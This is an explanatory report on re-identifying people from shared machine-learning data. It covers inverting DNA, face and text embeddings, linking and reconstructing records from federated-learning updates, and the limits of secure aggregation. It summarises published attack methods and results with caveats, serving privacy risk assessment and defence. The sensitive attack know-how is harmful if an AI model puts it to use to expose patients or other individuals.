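The clinic could match Ruth's row because it had its own scans to run through the hospital's encoder. Other named collections are harder to compare with embeddings. A face-search service accepts photographs but not another company's embeddings. A genetic database lists each person's variants, which can't be used to compare embeddings until somebody knows which stretch of the genome each embedding came from. A doctor's note may have no reference record, because nobody else has a copy. An attacker can instead use inversion to rebuild the photograph, sequence or note from its embedding, and then search with the rebuilt copy or read any name in it.

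An attacker usually trains a second model, called a decoder, to predict records from their embeddings. Public records of other people are enough to train it. In *LBFTI* (2026), a study of face reconstruction, the attacker also needs the target's embedding and the ability to submit any image to the encoder and collect the resulting embedding, but doesn't need to know how the encoder works inside. An attacker can also do without a decoder by guessing a record, encoding the guess and changing it until its embedding comes close to the target's.

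### Short windows of DNA

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) attacks three DNA encoders: Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) and DNABERT-2. Each encoder produces a vector for every piece of a sequence, and researchers commonly average these vectors into one embedding. Some information about the order of the letters survives the averaging, because each vector also depends on the letters around its piece.

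The researchers trained one decoder per encoder on windows of 10 to 100 letters from the public human reference genome, with at least 900,000 windows of each length. They then tested it on windows from other parts of the genome. Their score counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the rebuilt sequence into the true one:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{edits}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

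Random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44, depending on length. For windows of 25 letters, the decoder for Evo 2 averaged 0.997 and rebuilt 96% of windows without error, but the one for DNABERT-2 averaged only 0.528. Scores fell for longer windows, to about 0.67 at 100 letters even for Evo 2 and NTv2.

Even a perfect reconstruction of a 25-letter window of DNA doesn't by itself identify anyone, because people's genomes are nearly the same. Of 15,000 such windows taken from individual people, 14,647 were identical to the reference genome.

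To test identification, Kreuer and colleagues used 1,000 people from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection. The attacker has embeddings of several windows from one of these people and knows that they belong together. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, so each window yields two rebuilt sequences, *x̂*₁ and *x̂*₂. When the attacker knows where the windows lie, the score of candidate *c* is

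$$S(c)=\sum_{\text{windows}}\tfrac12\max\bigl(\text{sim}(\hat x_1,c_1)+\text{sim}(\hat x_2,c_2),\;\text{sim}(\hat x_1,c_2)+\text{sim}(\hat x_2,c_1)\bigr)$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the candidate's own two sequences. The maximum is there because nobody knows which copy corresponds to which. The candidate with the highest total is the attacker's answer.

An attacker who doesn't know the positions first searches the reference genome for where each rebuilt sequence fits best. The table gives the smallest number of windows tested at which the attacker named the right person at least 99% of the time. Each "variable" window contains a common variant, meaning one whose rarer form occurs on at least 5% of chromosomes.

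| Encoder | Average similarity | Variable windows, positions known | Variable windows, positions unknown | Random windows, positions known | Random windows, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.997 | 32 | 64 | 512 | 2,048 |
| NTv2 | 0.979 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.528 | 256 | never | 4,096 | never |

The small numbers for variable windows roughly match a count of bits. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, and a common variant gives roughly 0.5 to 1.5, so sixteen give about 8 to 24. Evo 2 and NTv2 both passed 90% with sixteen.

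DNABERT-2's decoder did not exactly rebuild any of the 338 tested windows that contained a personal variant. Yet in a separate test, 256 windows of similar quality were enough to identify people almost every time. The attack works because it only has to rank the candidates. Suppose a rebuilt window has 12 wrong letters out of 25, and the target and a stranger differ at one letter, which the decoder got right. The target then scores 13/25 = 0.52 and the stranger 12/25 = 0.48. The other errors lower both scores equally. If the decoder is right about such letters even slightly more often than chance, the target gains a small lead that adds up over hundreds of windows, just as weak features did in the earlier model.

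Inaccurate reconstructions are much less useful for identifying people when the sequences' positions in the genome are unknown. About three quarters of the sequences rebuilt from DNABERT-2 embeddings matched somewhere in the genome, but identification stayed close to chance, presumably because many matched in the wrong place. The two attacks also used slightly different scoring rules and candidate data, so the comparison is not exact.

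DNABERT-2's resistance also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. In a smaller test, the decoder scored 0.50 on the last layer, which the main experiment used, and 0.72 on the third. A laboratory that took its embeddings from an early layer would lose much of the protection.

The identification test favoured the attacker by always including the target among the candidates. Its windows were also shorter, at 25 letters, than the 70 and 100 used in the two research projects that Kreuer and colleagues cite as examples of current practice. Longer windows are harder to rebuild but contain more variants, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

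### Faces, judged by machines and by people

A rebuilt face can be matched to a name only if recognition software places the right person among its top candidates and somebody then picks that person from the shortlist. The software is needed because nobody can look through millions of photographs by hand. Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) tested both steps for four inversion methods in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*.

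The most successful method, Eigenfaces, produced the crudest pictures. It works without a trained decoder, adding blurred spots to an image one at a time while keeping the image's embedding as close as possible to the target's. With recognition models the researchers ran themselves, it put the right person on the shortlist at least 80% of the time, even among 5,000 people. The other three methods used trained decoders, and two of them produced much more realistic faces. The best of these three put the right person on the shortlist 40% of the time, and only in the smallest databases.

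The reconstructed pictures were less successful against commercial services. With 5,000 people enrolled in Microsoft's and Amazon's systems, the right person appeared among the top five matches for less than 5% of the Eigenfaces pictures and at most 1% of those from the other methods. Many of the wrong matches were to the same few people, which suggests that each method leaves a characteristic flaw in all its pictures.

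For the second test, 200 volunteers saw a rebuilt face beside five candidates from the researchers' own models. They did best with Eigenfaces, picking correctly about half the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper's headline figure of four times chance is the upper quartile, so it describes the most successful volunteers. Volunteers were more confident about the realistic pictures but picked the right person less often from them. An attack has to pass both tests in turn, so if people did equally well with shortlists from the commercial services, the whole attack would have succeeded for at most 2% or 3% of faces.

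Image generators have improved a great deal since then. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, started from a public generator that draws a portrait from one recognition system's embeddings. They trained a network of only three layers to translate other systems' embeddings into that form. They attacked six systems, four of them designed to protect privacy, and tested the portraits on four other recognition systems. On average, 68% to 84% of the portraits passed as the right person, compared with 5% to 8% when the generator received untranslated embeddings.

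These figures come from one-to-one checks, like unlocking a phone, and the researchers set each system to accept 1% of strangers. In a search among 5,000 strangers, the same setting would accept about 50. The portraits can therefore pass a lenient check, but the study doesn't show how often a search would find the people they depict.

Removing part of the embedding may not prevent reconstruction. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites earlier work that rebuilt faces accurately from partial embeddings. Some schemes scramble the stored embedding, but Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, found that three of them still revealed age, sex and ethnicity.

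All these encoders had been trained to recognise faces. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) ran inversion attacks on general image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, and found these encoders resistant. They also found that the encoders respond more to the surroundings than to the face, which would give a decoder less information about the face. But they warn that a failed inversion doesn't prove privacy, because the result depends on the generator and the attacker's effort.

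### Text, names and near misses

Until 2023, attacks on text embeddings recovered little more than a loose set of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, changed this with a method called vec2text. They treated inversion as a search for the text *x* whose embedding lies closest to the stolen embedding *e*:

$$\hat x=\arg\max_x\;\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

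Here *φ* is the encoder. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the attacker starts with a guess generated by a decoder. The attacker encodes this guess, then gives a second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model generates a corrected text, which the attacker encodes to repeat the process.

Most of the method's accuracy came from the corrections. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share recovered exactly to 41%, and following several candidate texts at once raised it to 92%. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an encoder from OpenAI, the method recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages averaging 81. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy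 of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and confirmed that the method is sensitive to length. They also recovered some passwords, which is evidence against the idea that an embedding keeps only the meaning of a text.

Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same attack on two of them and on GTR-base, the older encoder behind the 92% result. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

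| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These rates are lower than the 2023 rates partly because the attack made at most five corrections and followed only one candidate text. An attacker who made more corrections and followed more candidates would probably do better. The health instructions are chatbot prompts, often with stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so the 47.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for medical notes. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a small company could afford.

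For identification, recovering names matters more than recovering whole texts exactly. Morris and colleagues also attacked clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, into which other researchers had inserted invented names. The attack recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it got the full name right in 89%. A note full of errors can therefore still identify its patient. Conversely, the attack recovered one note about an infant on a ventilator nearly intact but changed the surname Arntson to Arpson, so anyone who looked up that name would find the wrong family or nobody.

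An attacker with a list of patients could correct such a mistake. Two different texts almost never have the same embedding, so the attacker could put each name on the list into the rebuilt note, encode the result and see which name produces the embedding closest to the stolen one.

### Is an embedding a one-way function?

Wenger and colleagues report that several face-recognition companies have told the public that their embeddings would reveal nothing sensitive if stolen, because they are only numbers. People sometimes put this more technically by calling an embedding a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

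Unlike a cryptographic hash, an embedding can be used to tell whether a guess is close. Websites store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash, and changing one letter of the password changes the whole hash, so a thief who has guessed all but one letter gets no sign of being close. Encoders are designed to give similar records similar embeddings. This makes embeddings useful for search, but it also lets vec2text check after every correction whether the text has improved.

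The claim is partly true, because a face encoder discards lighting, background and much else, so many different photographs could have produced nearly the same embedding. *DiffMI* (2025) concludes that exact reconstruction is ill-posed for this reason. Its rebuilt faces don't match the original photograph pixel by pixel, but they do match the right identity, which is enough for an attacker looking for a name.

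The attacker also doesn't have to consider every record that could exist. There are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, possible sequences of 25 DNA letters, but the human genome has only about three billion places where such a sequence can start, so a decoder trained on human DNA can ignore nearly all of those possibilities.

An embedding's capacity limits what can be reconstructed from it. Storing any 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, and an embedding of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288. But a brain scan is far too detailed to fit in a few hundred numbers, so a reconstruction of Ruth's scan would be at best a plausible brain with some of her features. None of these studies tried to invert brain embeddings, so it is unknown whether those features would be enough to find her.

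### Does a secret encoder help?

A hospital might try to protect its embeddings by not revealing which encoder produced them. Hiding only the encoder's internal workings isn't enough. OpenAI and Mistral already do this, but attackers need only send texts to their services. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method that doesn't need a trained decoder. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker uses the service's responses to learn which ones are getting closer to the original text.

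Hiding the encoder's name is also difficult if the encoder is public. The three DNA encoders produce 768, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, so an attacker can tell them apart by the length of an embedding. Many text encoders produce 768 numbers, so length is less helpful for text, but an attacker could still try them one by one.

Keeping the encoder private is a better defence, but not a complete one. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without any text that has gone through both. Two encoders give the same sentence quite different numbers, but sentences that are close together in one set of embeddings tend to be close together in the other, so the two sets have similar shapes.

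The vec2vec method learns to translate embeddings into those of a known encoder. The translated embeddings must be hard to tell from the encoder's own, translating them back must return the originals, and embeddings that were close together must stay close. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aims for the same result with simple linear maps, which need much less computing power.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia text and people's search questions. They then translated the embeddings of new texts of the same kind, in batches of 8,192, and checked whether each translation was closest to the known encoder's embedding of the same text. Between 82% and 100% were, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records, the range was 1% to 60% for encoders built on different underlying models.

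The researchers then tried to invert translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For the most favourable pair of encoders, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the email. Most of the leaked information was vaguer than vec2text's output. For example, an email to John listing some trades was reconstructed as a remark about future transactions and "John G".

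The attacker also needs many embeddings from the secret encoder. For one pair of encoders, the share of correct matches was 92% with a million embeddings and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000, the size of the hospital's release.

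## What leaks when raw data stay on local sites

Suppose six hospitals want a model that detects early dementia in brain scans, but none will let its scans leave the building. They can still train the model together by exchanging only what the training produces. According to the usual argument, nobody can identify a patient such as Ruth from this exchange because the scans stay where they are, whatever leaves describes the task and not the patients, it contains no names, and nobody can turn it back into scans.

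The scans do stay where they are. Whether the other claims hold depends on what the hospitals send in place of the scans.

### What leaves the site

In federated learning, a server sends each site a copy of the current model. The site trains its copy on its own records and sends back an update, which lists how much each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, has changed. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to sites with more records, and adds the average to the model:

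$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here *wₜ* is the model in round *t*, *Δₖ* is the update from site *k*, *nₖ* is the number of records at that site and *n* is the total across sites. Suppose training raises one parameter by 0.4 at a hospital with 1,000 scans and by 0.8 at a hospital with 3,000. The server then raises it by 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7, and the next round begins. An update has one number for each model parameter, often millions in total, and it mixes the effects of all the records the site trained on.

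Split learning instead divides the model between the site and a server. The site runs the first layers on a scan and sends the result, called intermediate features, to the server, which runs the remaining layers. These features are an embedding of a single scan, and the first layers are the encoder. Anyone with a copy of those layers, which another hospital in the project would usually have, can therefore try the same linkage and inversion attacks on the features as on a released file. Features from early layers may be especially revealing, as they were with the DNA encoder DNABERT-2.

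Sites can also send each other finished embeddings with diagnoses attached. The scans stay local, but each recipient gets one row per patient, just as the clinic did when it downloaded the hospital's file. Because the recipients are hospitals, they may also have named scans of the same people.

The claim that nothing about individual patients leaves the site is therefore false for split learning and shared embeddings. Federated learning is harder to assess because a model update has no separate row for an individual patient such as Ruth.

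### Recognising a person from an update

In the federated learning that phone keyboards use to improve their suggestions, each site is one person's device. The operators remove device identifiers from the updates, so it should not be possible to tell from the server who sent each one. *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (Orekondy, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full account of why removing identifiers may not be enough to keep the senders anonymous.

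The researchers attribute this to people's habits. If Alice mostly photographs cars and Bob mostly food, training on Alice's phone changes the model differently from training on Bob's. Her older photographs would change it in a similar way, because they also show cars. The researchers saw this in a model that recognises 19 kinds of object. For one user of the photo site Flickr, the parameters for ties, televisions and laptops changed most, whether the model trained on photographs available to the server or on others that were not. The attack identified this user almost perfectly. It mostly failed for a user whose photographs on the server featured cars and cups but whose other photographs featured chairs, ties and umbrellas.

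The server in this attack runs the training correctly but also tries to identify who sent each update. It already has some data from each person, such as public photographs or posts from an old account. It computes the updates that these data would produce and labels each with its owner. It trains a small neural network on these examples to identify the owner of an update, then applies the network to the anonymous updates.

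Orekondy and colleagues tested this on two collections of photographs, one of blog posts and one of restaurant and shop reviews. They either picked the known data at random from everything a person had produced or used only older data. (One photo collection, PIPA, had no dates, so they separated the photographs by album instead.)

| Collection | People | Right person, random known data | Times chance | Right person, older known data | Times chance |
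|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA photographs | 53 | 84.7% | 48 | 40.0% | 22 |
| OpenImages photographs | 327 | 51.9% | 175 | 31.9% | 106 |
| Blog posts | 55 | 50.1% | 29 | 47.6% | 25 |
| Yelp reviews | 118 | 25.2% | 28 | 18.9% | 19 |

The multiples of chance are based on average precision, which is high when a person's own updates rank above everyone else's. They range from 19 to 175 across the four collections, although the paper's introduction gives that range for PIPA alone. They also make large groups look easier to attack than they are, because a perfect attack scores about 53 times chance among 53 people and about 327 times chance among 327. The multiple is highest for OpenImages, but the attack identified the right person much less often there than on PIPA.

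The results with older data are the better guide because a random split can put two pictures from the same party on opposite sides, which again raises the problem of near-identical images. Keeping each album on one side of the split cut the success rate on PIPA by more than half.

A control experiment supports the explanation based on habits. When the researchers replaced each person's photographs with random ones from the whole collection, the attack's performance on PIPA fell to about 1.5 times chance. An attacker needs little data, since one known photograph per person was enough to reach 7 times chance on PIPA.

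The known data can be of a different kind from the training data. In a text-to-image variant, the server had only text about each person, while the phones trained on photographs. A network learned to judge whether the average embedding of a person's text and an update from a phone belonged to the same person. It reached an average precision of 76.3, where guessing gives 50. The text consisted of captions that software had written for the known photographs, because no suitable collection of people's own writing and photographs existed. The result therefore doesn't establish that anyone could match a person's forum posts to their photographs. People's own captions and conversations may have much less in common with their photographs than the generated captions do.

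The server can also search for a type of person. Using pictures of guitars or handguns, it found devices whose owners photographed such things, without any data from those owners. This method made mistakes too. A search for dumbbells turned up somebody who photographed bicycles, probably because both appear in pictures with other sports equipment.

Later work has confirmed that updates can be distinctive, but often in easier conditions. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) attributed updates to ten simulated vehicles with nearly 100% accuracy. They used motion-sensor recordings of 30 people, artificially divided so that each "vehicle" had a different mix of activities, such as walking and sitting. The server also had the sender's identity for each update in the first eight rounds, and only had to identify the same senders later, while they were still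 training on the same data. Orekondy's server had to connect an update to separate data about a person, which is closer to re-identification.

Akarma and colleagues report that capping the overall size of each update cut the attack's accuracy to 12.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. They say this worked because size had helped to tell senders apart, but their attack had already rescaled every update to the same size, so the result is hard to explain. It would be unwise to rely on capping until somebody reproduces the result.

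### Linking shuffled updates

An operator can put a separate service, called a shuffler, between the devices and the server. The shuffler removes sender information and passes the updates on in random order. The average is the same in any order, so training is unaffected. This is meant to stop the server from collecting one person's updates over many rounds, since a series of updates can reveal more than one alone.

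In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023) tried to reassemble the series of updates each participant had sent. Their method uses cosine similarity to compare every update in one round with every update in the next, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. It repeats this from round to round and needs no outside data about anyone.

The attacker sorts the updates into groups, and the measure of success is purity, the share of updates that come from the most common sender in their group. With 20 senders, each holding messages from a different newsgroup, purity was 1.0. But these senders were topics rather than people, and a newsgroup about hockey is easy to tell from one about cryptography. With 70 real speakers from a collection of conversations, purity was 0.50, compared with 0.15 for random grouping.

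The attack also works better when the model changes little between rounds, so that a sender's successive updates remain similar. The perfect score came from the slowest of three server settings. At a setting 100 times faster, purity on the newsgroups fell to 0.53. Projects often slow the changes towards the end of training, so shuffling may protect people least then. The pairing also assumes that everyone takes part in every round, which is rarely true of phones.

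Linking updates does not by itself name their sender, but once the server has joined ten updates into one series, identifying the sender of any one of them identifies the sender of all ten. The server may not need to inspect the contents of the updates. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) points out that network traffic reveals who communicates, when, and how often the same participants appear together, even when they exchange updates without a central server.

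### Finding one patient among several sites

When a hospital takes part in federated learning, recognising the sender of an update identifies the hospital, not Ruth, and the hospitals in a research project usually know each other anyway. The risk for patients is that the server might be able to tell that a particular person's records are among the thousands behind an update.

Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, tested whether a server can tell which of ten sites trained on a particular person's data. The server has some data from that person, but not the records the sites hold. It trains ten models on data that include the person and ten on data that don't, then runs more of the person's data through all twenty. It trains a classifier to distinguish the embeddings produced by the two groups of models. After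 the first round of federated training, the server runs the same data through the model each site returns and uses the classifier to predict whether that site trained on the person's data.

Five of the ten sites had data from the target, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy over 50 targets was 89% on artificial data, 64% on the lines of Shakespeare's characters and 50% on people's handwritten digits. The researchers had generated the artificial people to be clearly different from each other, which explains much of the gap between the artificial data and the other two datasets.

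Even these figures are for a server that held 75% of the target's data. The target also supplied half of the training data at each site that had any of the target's records. The researchers then reduced that half to 10% for ten targets who had been relatively easy to find. Accuracy fell from 68% to 54% for Shakespeare and from 67% to 48% for handwriting, but stayed above 90% on the artificial data. One scan of Ruth among 10,000 would be only 0.01% of a site's training data. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a server could find an ordinary patient at a large hospital in this way. Finding a patient could be easier if the site has few patients or the patient's records are very unusual.

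### Rebuilding records from an update

The server may not need to search for Ruth if it can reconstruct the records themselves. In many layers of a neural network, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. To decide how to change these parameters, training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. For a single record with input *x*, the gradient for the weights is the gradient for the bias multiplied by the input:

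$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\,x^{\top}$$

Suppose a record has the input (2, 5) and the gradient of the error with respect to one output's bias is 0.1. The gradient for that output's weights is then (0.2, 0.5), and anyone who receives both can divide the weight gradient by 0.1 to recover (2, 5) exactly.

Training on a batch of several records makes this harder because their gradients add up. If a second record has the input (4, 1) and a bias gradient of 0.3, it adds (1.2, 0.3) to the weight gradient. The total weight gradient is then (1.4, 0.8) and the total bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (3.5, 2), which matches neither record.

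A server that tampers with the model can separate the records again. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) simulated six hospitals training a small language model on medical reports. Before sending out the model, the server adds a layer of 1,000 units with rising thresholds, each of which responds only to inputs above its threshold. Subtracting one unit's gradient from its neighbour's leaves only the inputs between the two thresholds. If there is just one, the division recovers it exactly, and the server looks up the word or piece of a word it stands for.

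The hospitals trained on batches of 64, 128 or 256 sequences, each 32 tokens long. Across three collections of reports and three ways of dividing text into tokens, the server rebuilt 31% to 44% of sentences exactly. Larger batches reduced this rate only slightly. With one common tokenizer, the rate on discharge reports fell from 42.1% for batches of 64 to 37.3% for batches of 256.

These numbers are uncertain. When the researchers reran the experiment for a statistical test, one rate was 64.7% instead of 42.1%. The mechanism they describe also does not obviously explain such high rates, because even the smallest batch has 64 × 32 = 2,048 tokens to fit between 1,000 thresholds. Repeated words may help because they produce identical inputs, which can be mixed without harm.

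The conditions also favoured the attacker. The server saw each hospital's update separately, and the hospitals used no defences and did not check the model. The extra layer made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital would notice it by comparing the model with a published version. Parampottupadam and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for undefended systems.

Rebuilding sentences also does not necessarily identify patients. Most names had already been removed from the public reports, and many of the sentences are routine. In rebuilt discharge summaries, the server recovered only 9% to 18% of a list of 1,440 medical terms, which suggests that it recovered routine sentences more often than distinctive ones. Hospitals that train on their own unedited reports, names included, risk exposing more.

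### Can an honest server do the same?

A server that follows the rules can still try to rebuild a site's records by adjusting a guess until its gradient matches the one the site sent. An attacker can use similar trial and error to rebuild records from an embedding. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) recounts that researchers first rebuilt single examples from gradients and later extended the method to large batches and text, using image generators to help make the results realistic.

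Das, Amini and Wu (2024), in *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*, applied image-reconstruction attacks to skin photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, and report accurate reconstructions. Their measures compare each reconstruction with the original image but don't test whether someone could match the reconstruction to a patient.

Researchers disagree about how realistic this threat is. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that an honest server is unlikely to rebuild images by trial and error from modern, well-tuned models, even when a site trains on one image at a time. Its tests included a stronger version of the attack to rule out a weak method as the cause of the failures.

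In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) solve for the records exactly instead of adjusting guesses, using ideas from codes that recover lost data. Their result is much more worrying, because a server that only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. Earlier exact methods recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's parameters.

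The two results are compatible, because exact methods may work where trial and error fails. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked the simplest form of federated learning, in which a site sends the gradient from one batch. Many projects let each site train on many batches before it sends anything, which mixes the records further. The result doesn't show what an honest server could recover from those projects, but it undermines the claim that a large batch is enough protection.

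### Adding updates without seeing them

All the attacks on updates described so far require the server to have access to each site's individual update. But the server needs only the total, which secure aggregation lets it compute without access to the individual updates.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to sum their updates, which are 5, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B choose 20, A and C choose 7, and B and C choose 11. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

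| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 +7 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 +11 | −6 |
| C | 4 | −7 −11 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 32, −6 and −14. These add up to 12, the correct total, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server can't work out that A's update was 5, because a different update with different masks could also have produced 32.

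Real systems do this for every parameter. As *DisAgg* (2026) describes, they first round the updates to whole numbers and then use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, usually above four billion, like the hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever the update was. *FedPoP* (2025) describes a scheme in which each pair computes its mask from its own private keys and public keys that the server passes on, so the masks are never sent.

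If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 32 − 6 = 26 instead of A and B's true total of 8, because C's masks of 7 and 11 have not cancelled. Practical schemes therefore give the hospitals encrypted pieces of each other's secrets, so that those still connected can help the server remove the leftover masks. Each hospital also adds an extra mask, which keeps C's number hidden if it was only late.

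### What the total still reveals

Secure aggregation prevents an honest server from telling which hospital contributed what, but it doesn't limit how much the total reveals. Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C add up to 12. If A and B tell the server that theirs were 5 and 3, it can subtract them from the total and learn that C's was 4. With only two hospitals, either one that learns the total can subtract its own update to get the other's.

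A total can also expose part of an update when only one site contributes to that part. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the general case, in which every other site has a zero at some position, so the total there is the remaining site's value. This can easily happen with text, because many language models keep a separate set of parameters for each token, and training changes a token's set only if the token occurs. If only C's reports mention a rare disease, only C changes the parameters for the disease's name. The total then reveals that some hospital has such a patient, and perhaps how that hospital's model changed as a result. The paper proposes revealing the total at a position only when enough sites have contributed nonzero values.

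Some schemes add up updates in smaller groups. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) analyses schemes in which a group can lose enough connections that only one site remains. The group's total is then part of that site's own update.

Comparing totals from different rounds can also reveal a single site's update. Suppose the total is 12 when all three hospitals take part and 8 in the next round, when hospital C is absent. If the others' updates have barely changed, C's must have been about 4. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) states more generally that secure aggregation protects single updates within a round but sets no overall limit on leakage. Differential privacy can set such a limit, with some loss of accuracy.

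### Honest and malicious servers

Many proofs and experiments assume a server that is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the rules but analyses whatever it receives. This is a reasonable model of a trustworthy institution with an inquisitive employee. It doesn't cover an institution whose server hackers have taken over, or one that would break the rules to get the data.

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking any encryption. It could send A the real model and send B and C a version altered so that training leaves some layers unchanged. B and C would then contribute zeros for those layers, so the total there would be A's update. If the hospitals had no independent way to check each other's public keys, the server could also hand out its own keys and compute the masks. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*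 (2026) notes that protection against a cheating server usually requires ways for the sites to verify its behaviour. The hospitals could start by checking that they all received the same, published model, which would also expose the extra layer in the radiology attack.

Hiding each site's update from the server also makes it harder to catch a dishonest site. A site can sabotage the model by sending a false update, and a server that sees only totals can't inspect individual updates. *VeilFL* (2026) proposes a system for groups whose members take part anonymously. It links a member's faulty submissions to each other without revealing who sent them, and a separate committee can identify the member only after a set number of faults.

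Without such checks, adding up the updates might not stop the radiology attack either. The sum of updates from six hospitals with batches of 64 is much like one update from a batch of 384, and the attack lost only about five percentage points when batches grew from 64 to 256. The server would no longer know which hospital a rebuilt sentence came from, but a sentence containing Ruth's name would still identify her.

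## How risk changes from a test set to a population

AnatCL's embeddings linked 92.1% of the scans in OASIS-2 to another scan of the same person, but OASIS-2 covers only 150 people. The rate would probably be lower in a file of 10,000 patients, because a larger file is more likely to contain someone else's scan that resembles a patient's scan more closely than the patient's own earlier scan does.

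The test alone can't show how much lower the match rate would be in a larger file. If every scan is equally easy to match, so that the right scan outranks any given stranger's with the same probability, a rate of 92.1% against 149 strangers becomes 0.921^(10,000/149), or about 0.4%, against 10,000. But if 92.1% of scans are too distinctive to be confused with any stranger's, and the rest can never be matched, the rate stays at 92.1% however many people join the file. Both assumptions fit the test result, so a forecast depends on how much ease of matching varies between people.

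### More candidates, more lookalikes

Friedman and colleagues measured the decline on artificial data, which let them control how stable each feature was. With ten features, rank-1 accuracy fell from about 58% among 1,000 people to below 15% among 64,000. The fall was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of people, at about seven percentage points per doubling. Accuracy on their police photographs followed the same pattern between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because at that rate accuracy on the artificial data would reach zero soon after a quarter of a million people.

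The error rates for single pairs of records did not change with the size of the collection, but a search of a larger collection compares Ruth with more strangers. Suppose one in 10,000 pairs of strangers scores high enough to count as a match. A search among 149 strangers then produces at least one false match 1.5% of the time, and a search among 10,000 does so 63% of the time. A search among a million produces about a hundred false matches on average. Linkability also describes pairs. Bajar and colleagues note that it is largely insensitive to the number of people, so it can't predict how many patients an attacker would find in a larger file.

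The best wrong match also becomes more convincing as a collection grows. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues took police photographs of eight men and searched collections of three sizes for the most similar picture of somebody else. The average cosine similarity between the men and these lookalikes was 0.18 with 500 pictures, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with about 24,000. Volunteers studied photographs of each man and looked for him in a line-up that contained the lookalike instead. They picked the lookalike in 8% of line-ups when it came from the smallest collection, 9% for the middle one and 20% for the largest. Checking a match by eye is therefore a weaker safeguard for matches from a large collection.

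The size of the collection may not explain the whole increase in similarity. The largest collection came from a later release of the photographs, and similarity rose more when the collection grew almost fivefold, from 5,000 to 24,000 pictures, than when it grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000. The sample of eight men is also small.

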